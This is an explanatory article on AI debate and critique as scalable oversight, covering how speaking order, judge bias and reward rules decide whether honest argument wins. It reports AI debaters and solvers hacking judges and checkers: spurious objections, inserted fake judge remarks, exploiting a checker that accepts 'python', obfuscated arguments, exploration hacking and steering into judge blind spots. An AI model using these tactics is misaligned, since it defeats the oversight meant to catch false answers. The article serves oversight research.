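# How judges' procedural choices shape the outcome of AI debate and critique

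## Debate, consultancy and critique, and the choices left to the judge

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems whose answers the supervisor cannot check alone. Two systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, picks the answer that seems right. That choice can be used as the final answer or as a reward for training the two systems. Researchers consider debate a form of scalable oversight, which is supervision meant to keep working as AI systems become more capable than their supervisors. The most similar methods are consultancy, in which a single system argues for one answer, and the proposer-critic protocol, in which one system offers an answer and another looks for faults in it.

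Debate, consultancy and critique can each run under many different rules. Someone has to decide who speaks first, how long speeches can be, which documents the judge can open, and how the verdict affects the debaters' rewards. These decisions can determine whether the judge sides with the honest argument or with one that is merely persuasive.

Such methods are needed because of how developers train AI models today. People, or models standing in for them, rate a system's outputs, and training makes highly rated outputs more common. This works while the rater can tell good outputs from bad ones. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) lists ordinary cases where the rater may not be able to: a graduate-level physics solution takes expertise to confirm, a literature review takes hours to assess, and a timing bug in a program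 takes careful reasoning to find. Raters who can't tell whether an output is right will reward whatever sounds right, so the model will learn to produce convincing outputs even when they are wrong.

This problem has already come up in a real investigation. After AI agents took part in a hack involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the testing organisation METR had about 1,300 agent transcripts to examine, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). Hall and Thompson (2026) report in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* that METR had to use other AI models to read much of this material, and finished with doubts about whether those models had reported truthfully.

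### One question under each protocol

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), the paper that proposed the method, uses the example of a traveller asking where to go on holiday. One system answers Alaska and the other answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would choose Bali. The first system then points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, which favours Alaska, but the second replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one side has nothing left that could change the judge's mind. The judge then has to settle only the point where the argument ended, without comparing beaches, prices and February weather.

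In a consultancy the judge hears only the system arguing for Bali. The judge can ask about the cost or the flight, but the passport comes up only if the judge thinks of it, because the consultant has no reason to mention it. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, introduced consultancy as a baseline for debate. They assigned the consultant the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise, as a worst-case version of training on human ratings. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that anyone deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in effect judging a consultancy. But a chatbot is not assigned a wrong answer to defend half the time, so beating the experimental version is a fairly weak test of a protocol.

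Under the proposer-critic protocol, the proposer chooses its own answer, say Bali, and explains it. The critic replies that the passport will be late. Some versions then give the proposer a rebuttal, where it can bring up the expedited service. The judge accepts or rejects Bali. A rejection leaves the traveller with no destination, but the format suits work such as code or mathematical proof, where nobody has prepared two candidate answers in advance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests a version in which the critic is more like an inspector than an opposing advocate, because it may agree with the proposer.

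### The 2018 proposal

Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed the original debate game. Both agents see the question and state their answers, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and one agent's gain is the other's loss. The agents may choose any answer, including the same one, so neither has to lie. In many later experiments, researchers instead assigned one debater the wrong answer.

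Irving and colleagues reached the game by thinking about what people can supervise. Some tasks people can do themselves. Others they cannot do but can recognise when done well, such as a simulated robot's backflip. Beyond these lie answers whose flaws are too subtle to notice, so a second system has to point the flaws out, and then perhaps a further system has to point out what is wrong with the criticism. Debate follows this sequence as far as it needs to go. The authors compared it to the board game Go. A novice cannot tell whether a champion program's move is good, but can count the score once an equally strong opponent has played the game out. One game between strong players stands in for the enormous number of games that might have followed the move, and one line of argument stands in for all the arguments that bear on the question. (The paper also used complexity theory to work out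 how far a limited judge could reach in principle, which belongs with the later discussion of ruling on part of an argument.)

The comparison between debate and Go holds only if the stronger case tends to win. The rules of Go guarantee a correct count, but debate has no such rules, so the paper relies on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. It clearly states that experiments are needed to determine whether this is true in a given setting.

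"AI safety via debate" tested the idea on images because the language models of 2018 were too weak. The judge was a small image classifier trained to recognise handwritten digits from six randomly chosen bright pixels, and it got 59.4% right. In the debates, two debaters saw the whole image. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing single pixels until the judge had six. The judge then picked whichever of the two digits fitted the pixels better. The honest debater won 88.9% of the time. With four pixels instead of six, accuracy rose from 48.2% without debate to 85.2% with it. The debate figures are strict, because the experimenters played a separate game for each of the nine possible false digits and counted the image as a loss if the judge accepted any of them.

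OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a plain-language companion to the paper, describes a game in which two debaters argue about an image of a 5. The dishonest debater claims it is a 6 and reveals pixels along the bottom curve, which the two digits share. The honest debater responds by revealing pixels in the top right corner, where most 6s have none.

In the main version, the liar had to name its false digit before the first pixel was revealed. When the experimenters dropped that requirement and counted any wrong guess by the judge as a win for the liar, the honest side's success rate fell sharply, to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four, on the same images and with the same judge. The rule that debaters could reveal only bright pixels probably also helped the liar, because an honest player could not refute a false 8 by showing a dark spot where an 8 would have a stroke. Successful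 lies clustered on 8s and 9s.

The pixel game is weak evidence about real arguments because a debater could choose its pixels misleadingly but could not invent one, whereas a real argument can contain falsehoods. The researchers also had people argue in ordinary language about whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. The debaters could make false statements, but each could reveal one genuine pixel. The honest side usually won these informal games, and OpenAI adds that the players usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, to be fair to the liar.

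### Using a protocol once, and training with it

A judge can hold one debate and take the verdict as the answer. Most published experiments work this way because it takes few resources. The 2018 proposal was to use debate for training. The developer runs many debates, rewards each debater for winning, and adjusts the model to make winning speeches more likely. Usually one model plays both sides (self-play), so each side faces a harder opponent as the other improves. After training, a user can skip the debate and take the model's opening answer, which should by then be one that would withstand an opponent's criticism.

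In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained one Gemini model both to solve hard mathematics problems and to criticise solutions. A weaker Gemini model, kept fixed during training, acted as judge and voted eight times on each solution. The rewards depended on these votes and not on the correct answers. If six votes favoured the solver, for example, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

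The prompt strongly influences how a debater behaves in a single debate, but over a training run the reward becomes the main influence. Kenton and colleagues prompted one critic to be an honest broker and confirm correct solutions, but gave it more reward whenever the judge rejected a solution. The critic often conceded early in training and rarely did by the end. A critic with a more combative prompt ended up behaving the same way. Rules that look harmless in a one-off test may therefore not stay harmless once a model has had thousands of attempts to learn which behavior increases its reward.

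Full training runs are expensive, so many researchers use best-of-N instead. They sample several speeches from an untrained model and keep the one that a scorer rates highest. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had another model select the most persuasive of up to 16 candidate arguments. The research group Arcadia Alignment, in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), applied the method to proposer and critic separately. The strength of the selection can be calculated from the size of the pool and the number of draws. If a researcher draws n speeches with replacement from a pool of N, ranked from worst (1) to best (N), and keeps the best one drawn, the speech of rank r is kept with probability (r/N)ⁿ − ((r−1)/N)ⁿ. In a pool of 50, the top speech is therefore kept 2% of the time with one draw and about 18%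 of the time with ten.

Unlike best-of-N, training can produce a speech that was never in the pool and carry a trick learned on one question over to the next. When Kenton and colleagues trained their solver with no critic, it began inserting remarks written as if by the judge or the critic, and by 60% of the way through the run it did so in almost every answer. Arcadia Alignment therefore treats success under best-of-N as necessary but not sufficient for a protocol to work in training.

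### QuALITY and the hidden story

Much of the early evidence comes from a single reading test, *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021). It has 6,737 multiple-choice questions on texts averaging about 5,000 tokens. The question writers had read the whole text. To find the hard questions, the researchers gave other readers 40 seconds with the text and 5 more seconds to answer. The HARD subset contains the questions that most of these readers answered incorrectly, about half of the total. Readers with unlimited time got 89.1% of that subset right.

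Debate researchers turned this into a supervision problem by hiding the story from the judge. The debaters read the story and may quote from it, and software checks that the quotations are genuine. The judge sees two options, typically the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. Most of the stories are old science fiction, so general knowledge is little help. In one debate from Arnesen and colleagues, the question was why a family is travelling together. One debater said they were missionaries hoping to colonise planets, and quoted a character who plans a community full of children. The other said they were after money, and quoted a grandfather boasting of a hundred million dollars. Each quotation sounds decisive on its own, and the judge cannot read the text around it.

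Michael and colleagues used skilled human debaters and found that judges reached 84% accuracy in debates and 74% in consultancies. Khan and colleagues used AI debaters.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Debate has not always helped judges. Michael and colleagues found no difference between debate and consultancy when GPT-4 did the arguing. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) note that in earlier experiments with human debaters, debates of one or two turns did not significantly improve judges' accuracy.

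QuALITY tests debate under an information gap, since the debaters have read a passage that the judge has not. The long-term worry is a capability gap, where everyone sees the same material but the debaters reason better than the judge. Elasky and colleagues point out that debate's advantage on QuALITY shrinks when the judge can read the passage, which suggests that part of the gain comes from giving the judge evidence rather than from better checking. Later studies moved to mathematics, code and logic for this reason, and their results are more mixed. Results also vary with the kind of judge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debates about scientific and technological discoveries helped human judges, while the effect on weaker AI judges ranged from clear improvement to a loss of accuracy.

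### Measuring success

Judge accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the known correct answer. For consultancy, experimenters usually average the cases where the consultant argued for the right answer with those where it argued for the wrong one. Accuracy works well when each debate pits one right answer against one wrong one, but it can make a useless judge look accurate when a proposer picks its own answers. If the proposer is right 90% of the time, a judge who accepts everything scores 90%. Elasky and colleagues therefore use macro-F1, which scores the judge separately on correct and incorrect answers and averages the two. That judge gets about 0.95 on the correct answers and zero on the incorrect ones, averaging 0.47.

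Proposer accuracy is the share of the proposer's answers that are correct, whatever the judge decides. It matters most after training, because users will receive those answers. The two measures can move in opposite directions. Kenton and colleagues describe concurrent work in which proposers became more accurate while the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections.

The dishonest debater's win rate is the share of debates won by the side defending the wrong answer. When two equally matched debaters face a judge who must choose, this rate is one minus the judge's accuracy, as with the liar's 11.1% in the pixel game. The rate is more informative when the debaters differ in skill. Khan and colleagues ran a tournament among 20 debaters and rated each one separately on defending right and wrong answers. The more persuasive debaters had a larger advantage when defending the right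 answer, as a designer would hope.

### Who makes which choice

In most AI debates, the designer, who writes the rules, has settled nearly everything before the judge starts reading, whereas a courtroom judge runs the proceedings. The procedural choices divide as follows.

- Speaking order, and where each argument appears on the page: the designer fixes both.
- Sides: the designer decides whether to assign answers or let the debaters choose.
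- Length: the designer sets word limits and usually the number of rounds. In the experiments of Michael and colleagues the judge decided after each round whether to continue, at a small cost to the judge's own score.
- Evidence: the designer decides what the judge may see and whether software verifies quotations. Where the rules allow questions, the judge chooses what to ask.
- The judge's ability relative to the debaters: the designer settles this by choosing the judge.
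- The number of judges, and how to combine their votes: the designer again.
- Weighing the arguments: the judge decides how far to trust a speech, how much of it to check and how much to rely on prior belief, though the designer's instructions can push in either direction.
- What the verdict covers: the designer normally decides whether the judge rules on the whole answer or on one disputed step.
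- Rewards: the designer decides what a verdict is worth to each debater, and to the judge if the judge has a score.

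## What it takes for honesty to be the winning strategy

A developer who trains debaters on verdicts will get whatever behavior the verdicts reward, so the rules have to make honest argument the best way to win. Economists call this mechanism design, which means choosing rules so that people who pursue their own goals produce the result the rule-maker wants. An auctioneer, for example, can get a good price without knowing how bidders' brains work. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) applies this approach to AI agents. In the paper, the designer doesn't know an agent's goals or all of its capabilities, so they commit to a schedule of rewards and work out how different kinds of agents would respond.

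### Debate as a game

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, formalize the 2018 debate game. The players are the two debaters, their moves are answers and arguments, and the verdict determines their payoffs. In the basic version, the debaters know all the facts and hear everything the other side argues, while the judge has only the exchange and the result of one check. Kovařík and Carey treat the judge's habits as part of the rules rather than counting the judge as a player, so replacing the judge creates a different game even if the written rules stay the same.

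A strategy is a complete plan for playing a game. A best response is the strategy that does best against a particular strategy of the opponent, and a dominant strategy is a best response to every strategy the opponent might use. A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium when each is a best response to the other, so neither player can gain by switching alone.

Suppose that when one debater gives the true answer and the other a false one, the judge sides with the truth 80% of the time. When both tell the truth or both lie, the verdict is a coin toss. The first debater's chances of winning are then:

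| | Opponent tells the truth | Opponent lies |
|---|---|---|
| Debater tells the truth | 50% | 80% |
| Debater lies | 20% | 50% |

If the judge sides with the truth more than 50% of the time, telling the truth wins more often than lying whatever the opponent does, so honesty is the dominant strategy. If the judge sides with the truth less often than that, say 40% of the time, lying is dominant instead.

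Some guarantees are weaker than dominance, such as those that hold only in a Stackelberg equilibrium, where one player commits to a strategy first and the other sees it and plays the best response. Suppose one debater, Alice, defends a false claim with two supporting steps, one of them false, and her opponent, Bob, has time to check only one. If Bob knows where Alice puts the falsehood, he checks that step and wins every time. But neither choice of step wins against both ways of lying, so if Alice changes her habit, Bob has to learn it again. If Bob instead chose the step by tossing a coin, he would catch Alice half the time whatever she did. If one catch in ten separate runs were enough to defeat her, she would get away with the lie about once in a thousand attempts.

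In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) build a protocol on a refined version of that coin toss and show that it makes honesty a dominant strategy for both sides. The best earlier protocol for the same problems offered only a Stackelberg guarantee. They argue that this difference matters for training because debaters learn a dominant strategy much more stably than one that depends on what the opponent is currently doing.

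### Truth and belief

In the table above, telling the truth means giving the true answer, which can differ from the answer the debater believes. The two are always the same in Kovařík and Carey's model, because the debaters know all the facts, but a real model can be sincerely wrong. Suppose it learned that expedited passports take two weeks, and the passport office has since ended the service. When it recommends Bali, it argues in good faith for a false claim. A model can also give an answer it believes is false, because it expects the judge to accept it, and happen to be right. And when an experimenter assigns a debater to the wrong side, the debater argues against its beliefs without having chosen to deceive anyone.

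A judge who sees only the exchange cannot tell a sincere error from a lie, and so penalizes both equally. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) defines honesty as giving correct answers. Researchers can test whether answers are correct when they have an answer key, but nobody can yet reliably tell what a model believes.

Under this definition, a model that doesn't know the answer has no reason to admit it if a confident guess wins more often. Irving and colleagues propose that the judge reward a debater for admitting ignorance, provided the debater successfully argues that the ignorance is justified. Without that condition, a debater could safely answer every question with "nobody knows."

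### Completeness and soundness

Theorists want a debate protocol to be both complete and sound. It is complete if an honest debater can always defend a true claim, and sound if an honest opponent can always defeat a false one, whatever the other side tries. A judge could achieve completeness alone by accepting every claim, or soundness alone by rejecting every claim.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) states both requirements as probabilities of winning. The defender of a true claim has a strategy that wins with probability at least c, and the opponent of a false claim has one that wins with probability at least 1 − s. With c = 0.9 and s = 0.2, an honest defender can win at least 90% of the time, and an honest opponent can keep a lying defender from winning more than 20% of the time. If c and 1 − s are both above one half, the honest side can expect to win more often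 than it loses.

Guarantees also differ in how many questions they cover. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) counts a protocol as successful if every equilibrium leads to correct answers on almost all questions, while Li and colleagues prove a guarantee for each question separately. The "almost all" standard allows a small group of questions on which lying is the better strategy.

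The proofs also take the judge's answers to the simplest questions as given. At best, they show that a short debate reaches the verdict this judge would have reached after hearing every possible argument. They don't show that the verdict is true, and Buhl and colleagues list its truth as an assumption that still needs evidence.

### The case for debate, premise by premise

The claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie packs several premises together. With one more about training, the argument for debate runs:

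1. A false answer has a flaw.
2. The opponent can find the flaw.
3. The rules let the opponent show it.
4. The judge credits real flaws more often than invented ones.
5. Training leads the debaters to discover all this.

Most false answers contain a mistake that somebody could point to, but some are wrong only as a whole. Irving and colleagues give the example of a simulation with randomness in every step. A liar can choose the random part of each step so that every step looks ordinary but the end result is extremely unlikely, like a thousand coin tosses that all come up heads. The opponent has no false step to attack. *automated alignment is harder than you think* raises a related worry, that debate has no good way to add up correlated evidence. Ten newspaper reports are weak support if all ten copied one agency story, even though each report is genuine. An opponent can expose this when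 the shared source is easy to name, but doing so is much harder when the overlap is spread thinly over dozens of considerations.

The scope of the verdict affects whether honesty wins, because a judge who rules on one disputed step never weighs all the points together. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that opponents can attack overconfidence itself as a flaw.

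Even when a liar's argument contains a flaw, a much weaker opponent may miss it, which is one reason to have the same model play both sides. Irving and colleagues also suggest letting each debater read the other's activations, the numbers a network computes as it works. They expect this to make a deliberate lie trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute. The assumption that an honest debater can expose the flaw is weakest here, because a liar can build an argument so tangled that an equally able opponent knows it is wrong but cannot locate the mistake (an obfuscated argument). The designer can influence the search for flaws by choosing the debaters, what they may read and how much computing time each gets.

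An opponent who has found the flaw still needs room to show it, so speaking order, length and access to evidence all matter. Kovařík and Carey analyze a simple debate where the only arguments are single facts, always true, and each side may reveal N of them. If the answer depends on N facts or fewer, either debater can show the judge all of them, and the true answer is the best one to give. If it depends on even one more, the outcome on some questions can be as wrong as possible. For example, if the question is whether all twelve parts of a machine work, and they do, the honest debater has to show the judge all twelve, while the other debater only has to talk about something else. A dishonest debater can also stall by raising an unlikely problem that has an equally unlikely fix. This sharply lowers the judge's confidence, and the honest debater has to use a turn to restore it.

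Honesty is harder to win with in this model than in most real debates, because the model's debaters cannot make general claims. Ordinarily, the honest side could say that all twelve parts work and challenge the opponent to name one that doesn't. The judge would then need to check only that part. Kovařík and Carey expect such claims and commitments to save a lot of time, but the challenge works only if the rules require the opponent to answer it.

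Even when a flaw is in plain view, it gives the honest side no advantage if the judge finds invented flaws equally convincing. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each read a six-speech AI debate about a detective story and choose between the real culprit and an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, one side's speeches used jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an early anchoring claim, while the facts of the story stayed the same. Verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards the side using these devices, whether or not it was accusing the right person.

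That estimate is rough (the 95% interval runs from 2.9 to 14.2 points), and none of the four devices had a significant effect on its own. The experimenters also kept only debates in which the device had already swayed at least one AI judge. This makes the effect look larger than it would be for rhetoric picked at random, but training would select for persuasive rhetoric in much the same way. The one-sided use of the devices is a better reason for caution, because much of the effect might cancel out if both debaters learned them. The danger would then come from devices that help dishonest debaters more than honest ones.

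The procedural choices that bear on whether honesty wins are who judges, what instructions they get, how many of them vote and what they can check. Irving and colleagues argue that above some threshold of judging ability, debate is limited mainly by the debaters' ability, but they leave open whether people are above that threshold.

Even if honest play is optimal, training may also fail to reach it. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both debaters become honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then lose to a debater that starts lying again. Buhl and colleagues worry most about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training cannot reinforce them. For example, a debater might hide a good counterargument from people by never using it. Buhl and colleagues have some early ideas for ruling this out but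 no reliable method, and they don't think anyone can yet make a strong safety argument from debate. The reward rules most directly affect whether training reaches honest play. Kenton and colleagues conclude from their own training runs that players will probably hack the judge by default unless the designer restricts them.

### Two judges who are right 80% of the time

An accurate judge does not guarantee that honesty is the winning strategy, because accuracy is an average across questions and debaters respond to particular ones.

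Imagine two judges who each hear debates on the same 100 questions, and who each side with the truth in 80 of them when one debater is honest and the other lies. The erratic judge has a one-in-five chance of siding with the lie on every kind of question. The predictable judge always sides with the lie on the same 20 questions, perhaps because they turn on a statistical fallacy that this judge never notices, and never errs on the other 80. Against an opponent who always tells the truth, a debater can expect this many wins:

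| Debater's strategy | Erratic judge | Predictable judge |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth on all 100 questions | 50 | 50 |
| Lie on all 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Lie only on the 20 that the predictable judge gets wrong | 44 | 60 |

In the bottom row, both debaters tell the truth on 80 questions, and each wins 40 of them under either judge. On the other 20 questions, lying wins 4 times with the erratic judge and 20 times with the predictable one.

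Honesty is therefore the dominant strategy on every question with the erratic judge, and two well-trained debaters should end up giving 100 true answers. With the predictable judge, lying is dominant on 20 questions, so both debaters learn to lie on those, and the trained system gives 80 true answers and 20 false ones. An experimenter who measured only judge accuracy would have rated the two judges the same and missed the difference in incentives.

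A less accurate judge can give debaters better incentives. Against an honest opponent, lying is the better strategy on any question where the debater has more than a 50% chance of fooling the judge. A judge who errs at random on 40% of every kind of question never gives the debater that chance, so honesty is still the better strategy on every question, even though this judge is right only 60% of the time.

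Random errors by the checker slow learning. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies on the imperfect checkers that developers use in training, gives a formula for the slowdown. If a checker randomly accepts a share ρ⁺ of bad answers and rejects a share ρ⁻ of good ones, the learning signal is multiplied by 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻. This factor is 0.6 when both rates are 20% and 0.2 when both are 40%. The signal still points in the right direction as long as the two rates add up to less than one.

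Even errors that always fall on the same questions can do little harm if nobody can predict them. Suppose a debater knew that the predictable judge had 20 blind spots but not where they were. If the debater lied on 20 questions at random, they would win 44 debates, the same number as with the erratic judge. Gupta and Joshi report a similar result from training. When experimenters reversed the reward on 40% of mathematics questions, one model still scored 72.0% on a standard test, compared with 75.9% when trained with correct rewards. But tolerance varies between models, and another collapsed at 30%.

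In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can learn the pattern in a checker's errors, and what happens when it does. They trained models on decimal arithmetic using a checker with planted errors. Random errors at rates of 20% and 50% mostly just delayed learning. In another run, the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", and accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. The model had learned to write something resembling Python code and attach an arbitrary number. When the accepted word was "Certainly", the model put it in front of mostly sound working, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The checker's error rate at the start of training did not predict whether learning would be delayed, plateau or collapse, and it could collapse even when that rate was very low.

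These experiments had no opponent to point out that the number was arbitrary, and debate is supposed to supply one. An opponent helps less, though, when the judge errs in weighing the two sides, and judges do err in regular ways. Elasky and colleagues note that AI judges tend to favour longer answers, answers in certain positions and text like their own. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias*, also warn of systematic errors from human evaluators' biases.

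Debaters may also be able to choose what the judge has to rule on. Even if a judge is wrong about only 1% of the questions people normally ask, trained debaters could steer their arguments until most of the questions reaching the judge fall within that 1%, as the UK AI Security Institute paper *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* points out. The paper proposes letting the opponent overrule the judge's answers on a small, fixed share of questions, so that a claim survives only if its support does not depend on any set of answers that small.

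Someone then has to decide how large the share should be, and the judge's error rate is hard to measure where no answer key exists. One suggestion in the discussion of the proposal is to raise the share until debate stops making progress on the task, then lower it slightly. This finds a limit that still allows progress on the task, but it doesn't reveal the judge's true error rate.

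## Who speaks first, who speaks last, and where each argument appears

A designer can measure a judge's position bias, the tendency to favor an argument because of where it appears, without an answer key. The designer shows the judge two arguments, then shows the same two in the opposite order. If a judge comparing travel destinations picks Bali when the case for Bali comes first, and Alaska when the case for Alaska comes first, the order probably determined the verdict.

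This tendency is position bias, and it is a flaw in how the judge reads, since the words are the same both times. Speaking last brings a different advantage, which comes from the rules of the debate. Suppose the debater for Bali ends the debate by saying that the passport office now issues passports in a day. The debater for Alaska may know this is false but has no speech left to say so, and even a judge without position bias must then decide with the claim unanswered. The two advantages are easy to confuse because the last speech is normally also the last thing the judge reads, but a remedy for one may not help with the other.

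### Which place AI judges prefer

In *BayesJudge*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) had three AI models compare pairs of summaries in both orders, with random variation in the models' output switched off. The judges could call a tie. The table covers only the pairs on which a judge's verdict changed when the order was reversed.

| Judge | Pairs with conflicting answers | Chose the first both times | Chose the second both times | Other conflicts |
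|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 1 | 794 | 113 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 27 | 273 | 29 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 38 | 68 | 36 |

Zhang and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that separates the effect of a summary's quality from the effect of its position. Their estimates imply that if two summaries were equally good and the judge did not call a tie, Claude Haiku 4.5 would pick the second about 99% of the time, GPT-4o-mini about 76% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash about 55%. The DeepSeek estimate is consistent with no position bias.

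*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) reports the opposite preference for GPT-4o-mini. On each of 29 tasks, ranging from writing to mathematics, the judge compared the same two responses 50 times. Response A, which Yagubyan treats as the one in first position, won most of the comparisons on 21 tasks (72%). With GPT-4.1-mini as judge, Response A did so on 17 tasks, which could easily be chance.

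The 72% result is weaker evidence of position bias than the summary experiment. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, had written every Response A, and the larger GPT-4o had written every Response B, so the judge may have preferred its own writing, as Yagubyan acknowledges. The paper also describes randomising the order from trial to trial. If the labels A and B stayed with the same responses when the order changed, the 72% does not measure position bias.

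Yagubyan's repeated trials show how much verdicts vary when the judge and the two responses stay the same. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict for the task. With random variation switched off, the figure fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Some of the conflicts that appear when the responses swap places are therefore noise. But noise should favour the first and second positions about equally often, so it cannot explain a count like 794 to 1.

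GPT-4o-mini thus appears to favour the second place on summaries and perhaps the first on a mixture of tasks. Yagubyan's design may explain part of that reversal, but other studies also found that the preferred place varies. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, had six models score texts by choosing one of five written descriptions. They rotated the descriptions through all five places, so a judge that ignored place would choose each place 20% of the time. On summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last place 31% of the time and the first 12%, while GPT-OSS-20B leaned towards the first. Both preferences held across four datasets. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, collected more than 410,000 judgments from 21 AI judges in both orders, and found that the effect of order differed between judges in size and direction.

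An AI judge's preference for the first or second speaker may disappear or reverse when the model, prompt or type of task changes, so designers cannot rely on a general rule such as "AI judges favour the second speaker" to correct for it. They have to measure the preference on the debates the judge will evaluate, and measure it again after replacing the judge.

All of these judges rated texts that did not argue with each other. Suttle and Lillis (2026) came closer to debate in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*. They took 15 appeal cases on which the real judges had disagreed, had four AI models write arguments for each party, and gave opposing arguments to 20 AI judges, some of which were the same model with different reasoning settings. Across the judges, the stronger advocate typically won 58% to 71% of the time.

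A judge near the bottom of that range may be hard to sway, but Suttle and Lillis point out that it could instead be unable to tell a good argument from a bad one and be choosing by position. Their follow-up tests, some of which varied the order of the parties, suggest that this may be true of at least some of the models. A designer who wants an independent-minded judge should therefore test how it responds when the arguments swap positions before treating resistance to persuasion as a good sign.

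### What a favoured seat does to the incentives

The effect of a favoured place is easiest to calculate in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, so zero means an even chance. Cai and colleagues model a side's log-odds of winning as its quality minus its opponent's, plus a fixed amount if it has the favoured place or minus that amount if its opponent does.

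Suppose that being right adds 0.8 to a debater's log-odds of beating a liar, and that the favoured seat adds 1.2 while the other seat subtracts 1.2. In the favoured seat, the honest debater has log-odds of 0.8 + 1.2 = 2.0 and wins 88% of the time. In the other seat, the honest debater has log-odds of 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4 and wins 40% of the time. If the honest debater gets each seat half the time, it wins 64% of debates, compared with 69% if seats had no effect.

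With the same judge and the same arguments, an experimenter would report a judge accuracy of 88% if the correct answer were always in the favored position and 40% if it were always in the disfavored one.

For training, the more important question is whether the seat can make lying pay. Against an honest opponent, a debater wins this often:

| Debater's strategy | Good seat | Bad seat | No favoured seat |
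|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | 77% | 23% | 50% |
| Lie | 60% | 12% | 31% |

A debater in either seat wins more often by being honest, even against a lying opponent. In the favoured seat, a liar fools the judge 60% of the time, while an honest debater would win 77%. But the bias reduces the advantage of honesty. Telling the truth raises the win rate by 17 percentage points in the favoured seat and 11 in the other, compared with 19 when neither seat is favoured.

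This reassuring result depends on a speaking position helping honest and dishonest debaters equally. If speaking first helped liars more, perhaps because an early false claim influences how the judge reads everything after it, lying could become the better strategy for the first speaker.

### Random seating, swapping and ties

The simplest remedy is to assign the seats by coin toss. Neither answer then has a systematic advantage, and the honest side's chance of winning averages 64%. Each single debate is still as unfair as before, because the honest side has either an 88% or a 40% chance, depending on its seat. Random assignment therefore does little for someone who needs the answer to one question. In training, the advantage evens out over many debates, but it still adds noise to every reward.

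The designer can remove that luck by having the judge read each debate in both orders and averaging the honest side's two chances of winning. The honest side then gets 64% every time, which is still below the 69% that an unbiased judge would give. Cai and colleagues show that, in general, averaging the chances from two orders does not recover the preference that the judge would have without the seat effect.

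Averaging the log-odds from the two orders, 2.0 and −0.4, gives 0.8, the effect of truth. Half the difference between them is 1.2, the effect of position. Zhang and colleagues prove that judging both orders identifies both effects, provided that the judge's only bias is a constant preference for one position. A single order cannot identify them, because log-odds of 2.0 could mean a fairly good argument in a favored position or a very good argument in a neutral one. In practice most judges give a verdict and not a probability, so the designer has to estimate these effects from many verdicts.

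A third method is to take one verdict in each order and call the result a tie if they conflict. In the example, the honest side wins in both orders in 35% of debates, the liar wins in both in 7%, and the other 58% are ties. The honest side wins 83% of the debates that produce a winner.

The 83% figure leaves out the ties, which make up more than half of the debates. If the designer counts each tie as half a win for each side, the honest debater's expected reward falls back to 64%, the same as with averaging. Discarding the ties keeps the figure at 83%, but the discarded debates will tend to be the close ones, where a supervisor most needs help.

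Swapping the order doubles the judge's reading, and full balance requires even more when there are more than two things to arrange. Xu and colleagues found that, for the judges that benefited, three random orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement available from ten, and five gave about 85%. Skipping this step can distort the results of best-of-N experiments. In their tests, changing the order of the scoring descriptions changed which candidate came top on 15% to 41% of prompts.

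None of these methods corrects an error that moves with the argument. A judge impressed by length or jargon will be impressed by a long or jargon-filled speech in either position. This is probably why Xu and colleagues found that removing position bias improved agreement with human ratings mainly for judges that had been strongly biased. In their 2024 experiments, Kenton and colleagues found that using both orders of the answers had little effect on judge accuracy. Their judges may still have favoured certain positions, because assigning positions at random and swapping them can give the same average accuracy, as in the example above.

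### Why some speeches cannot change places

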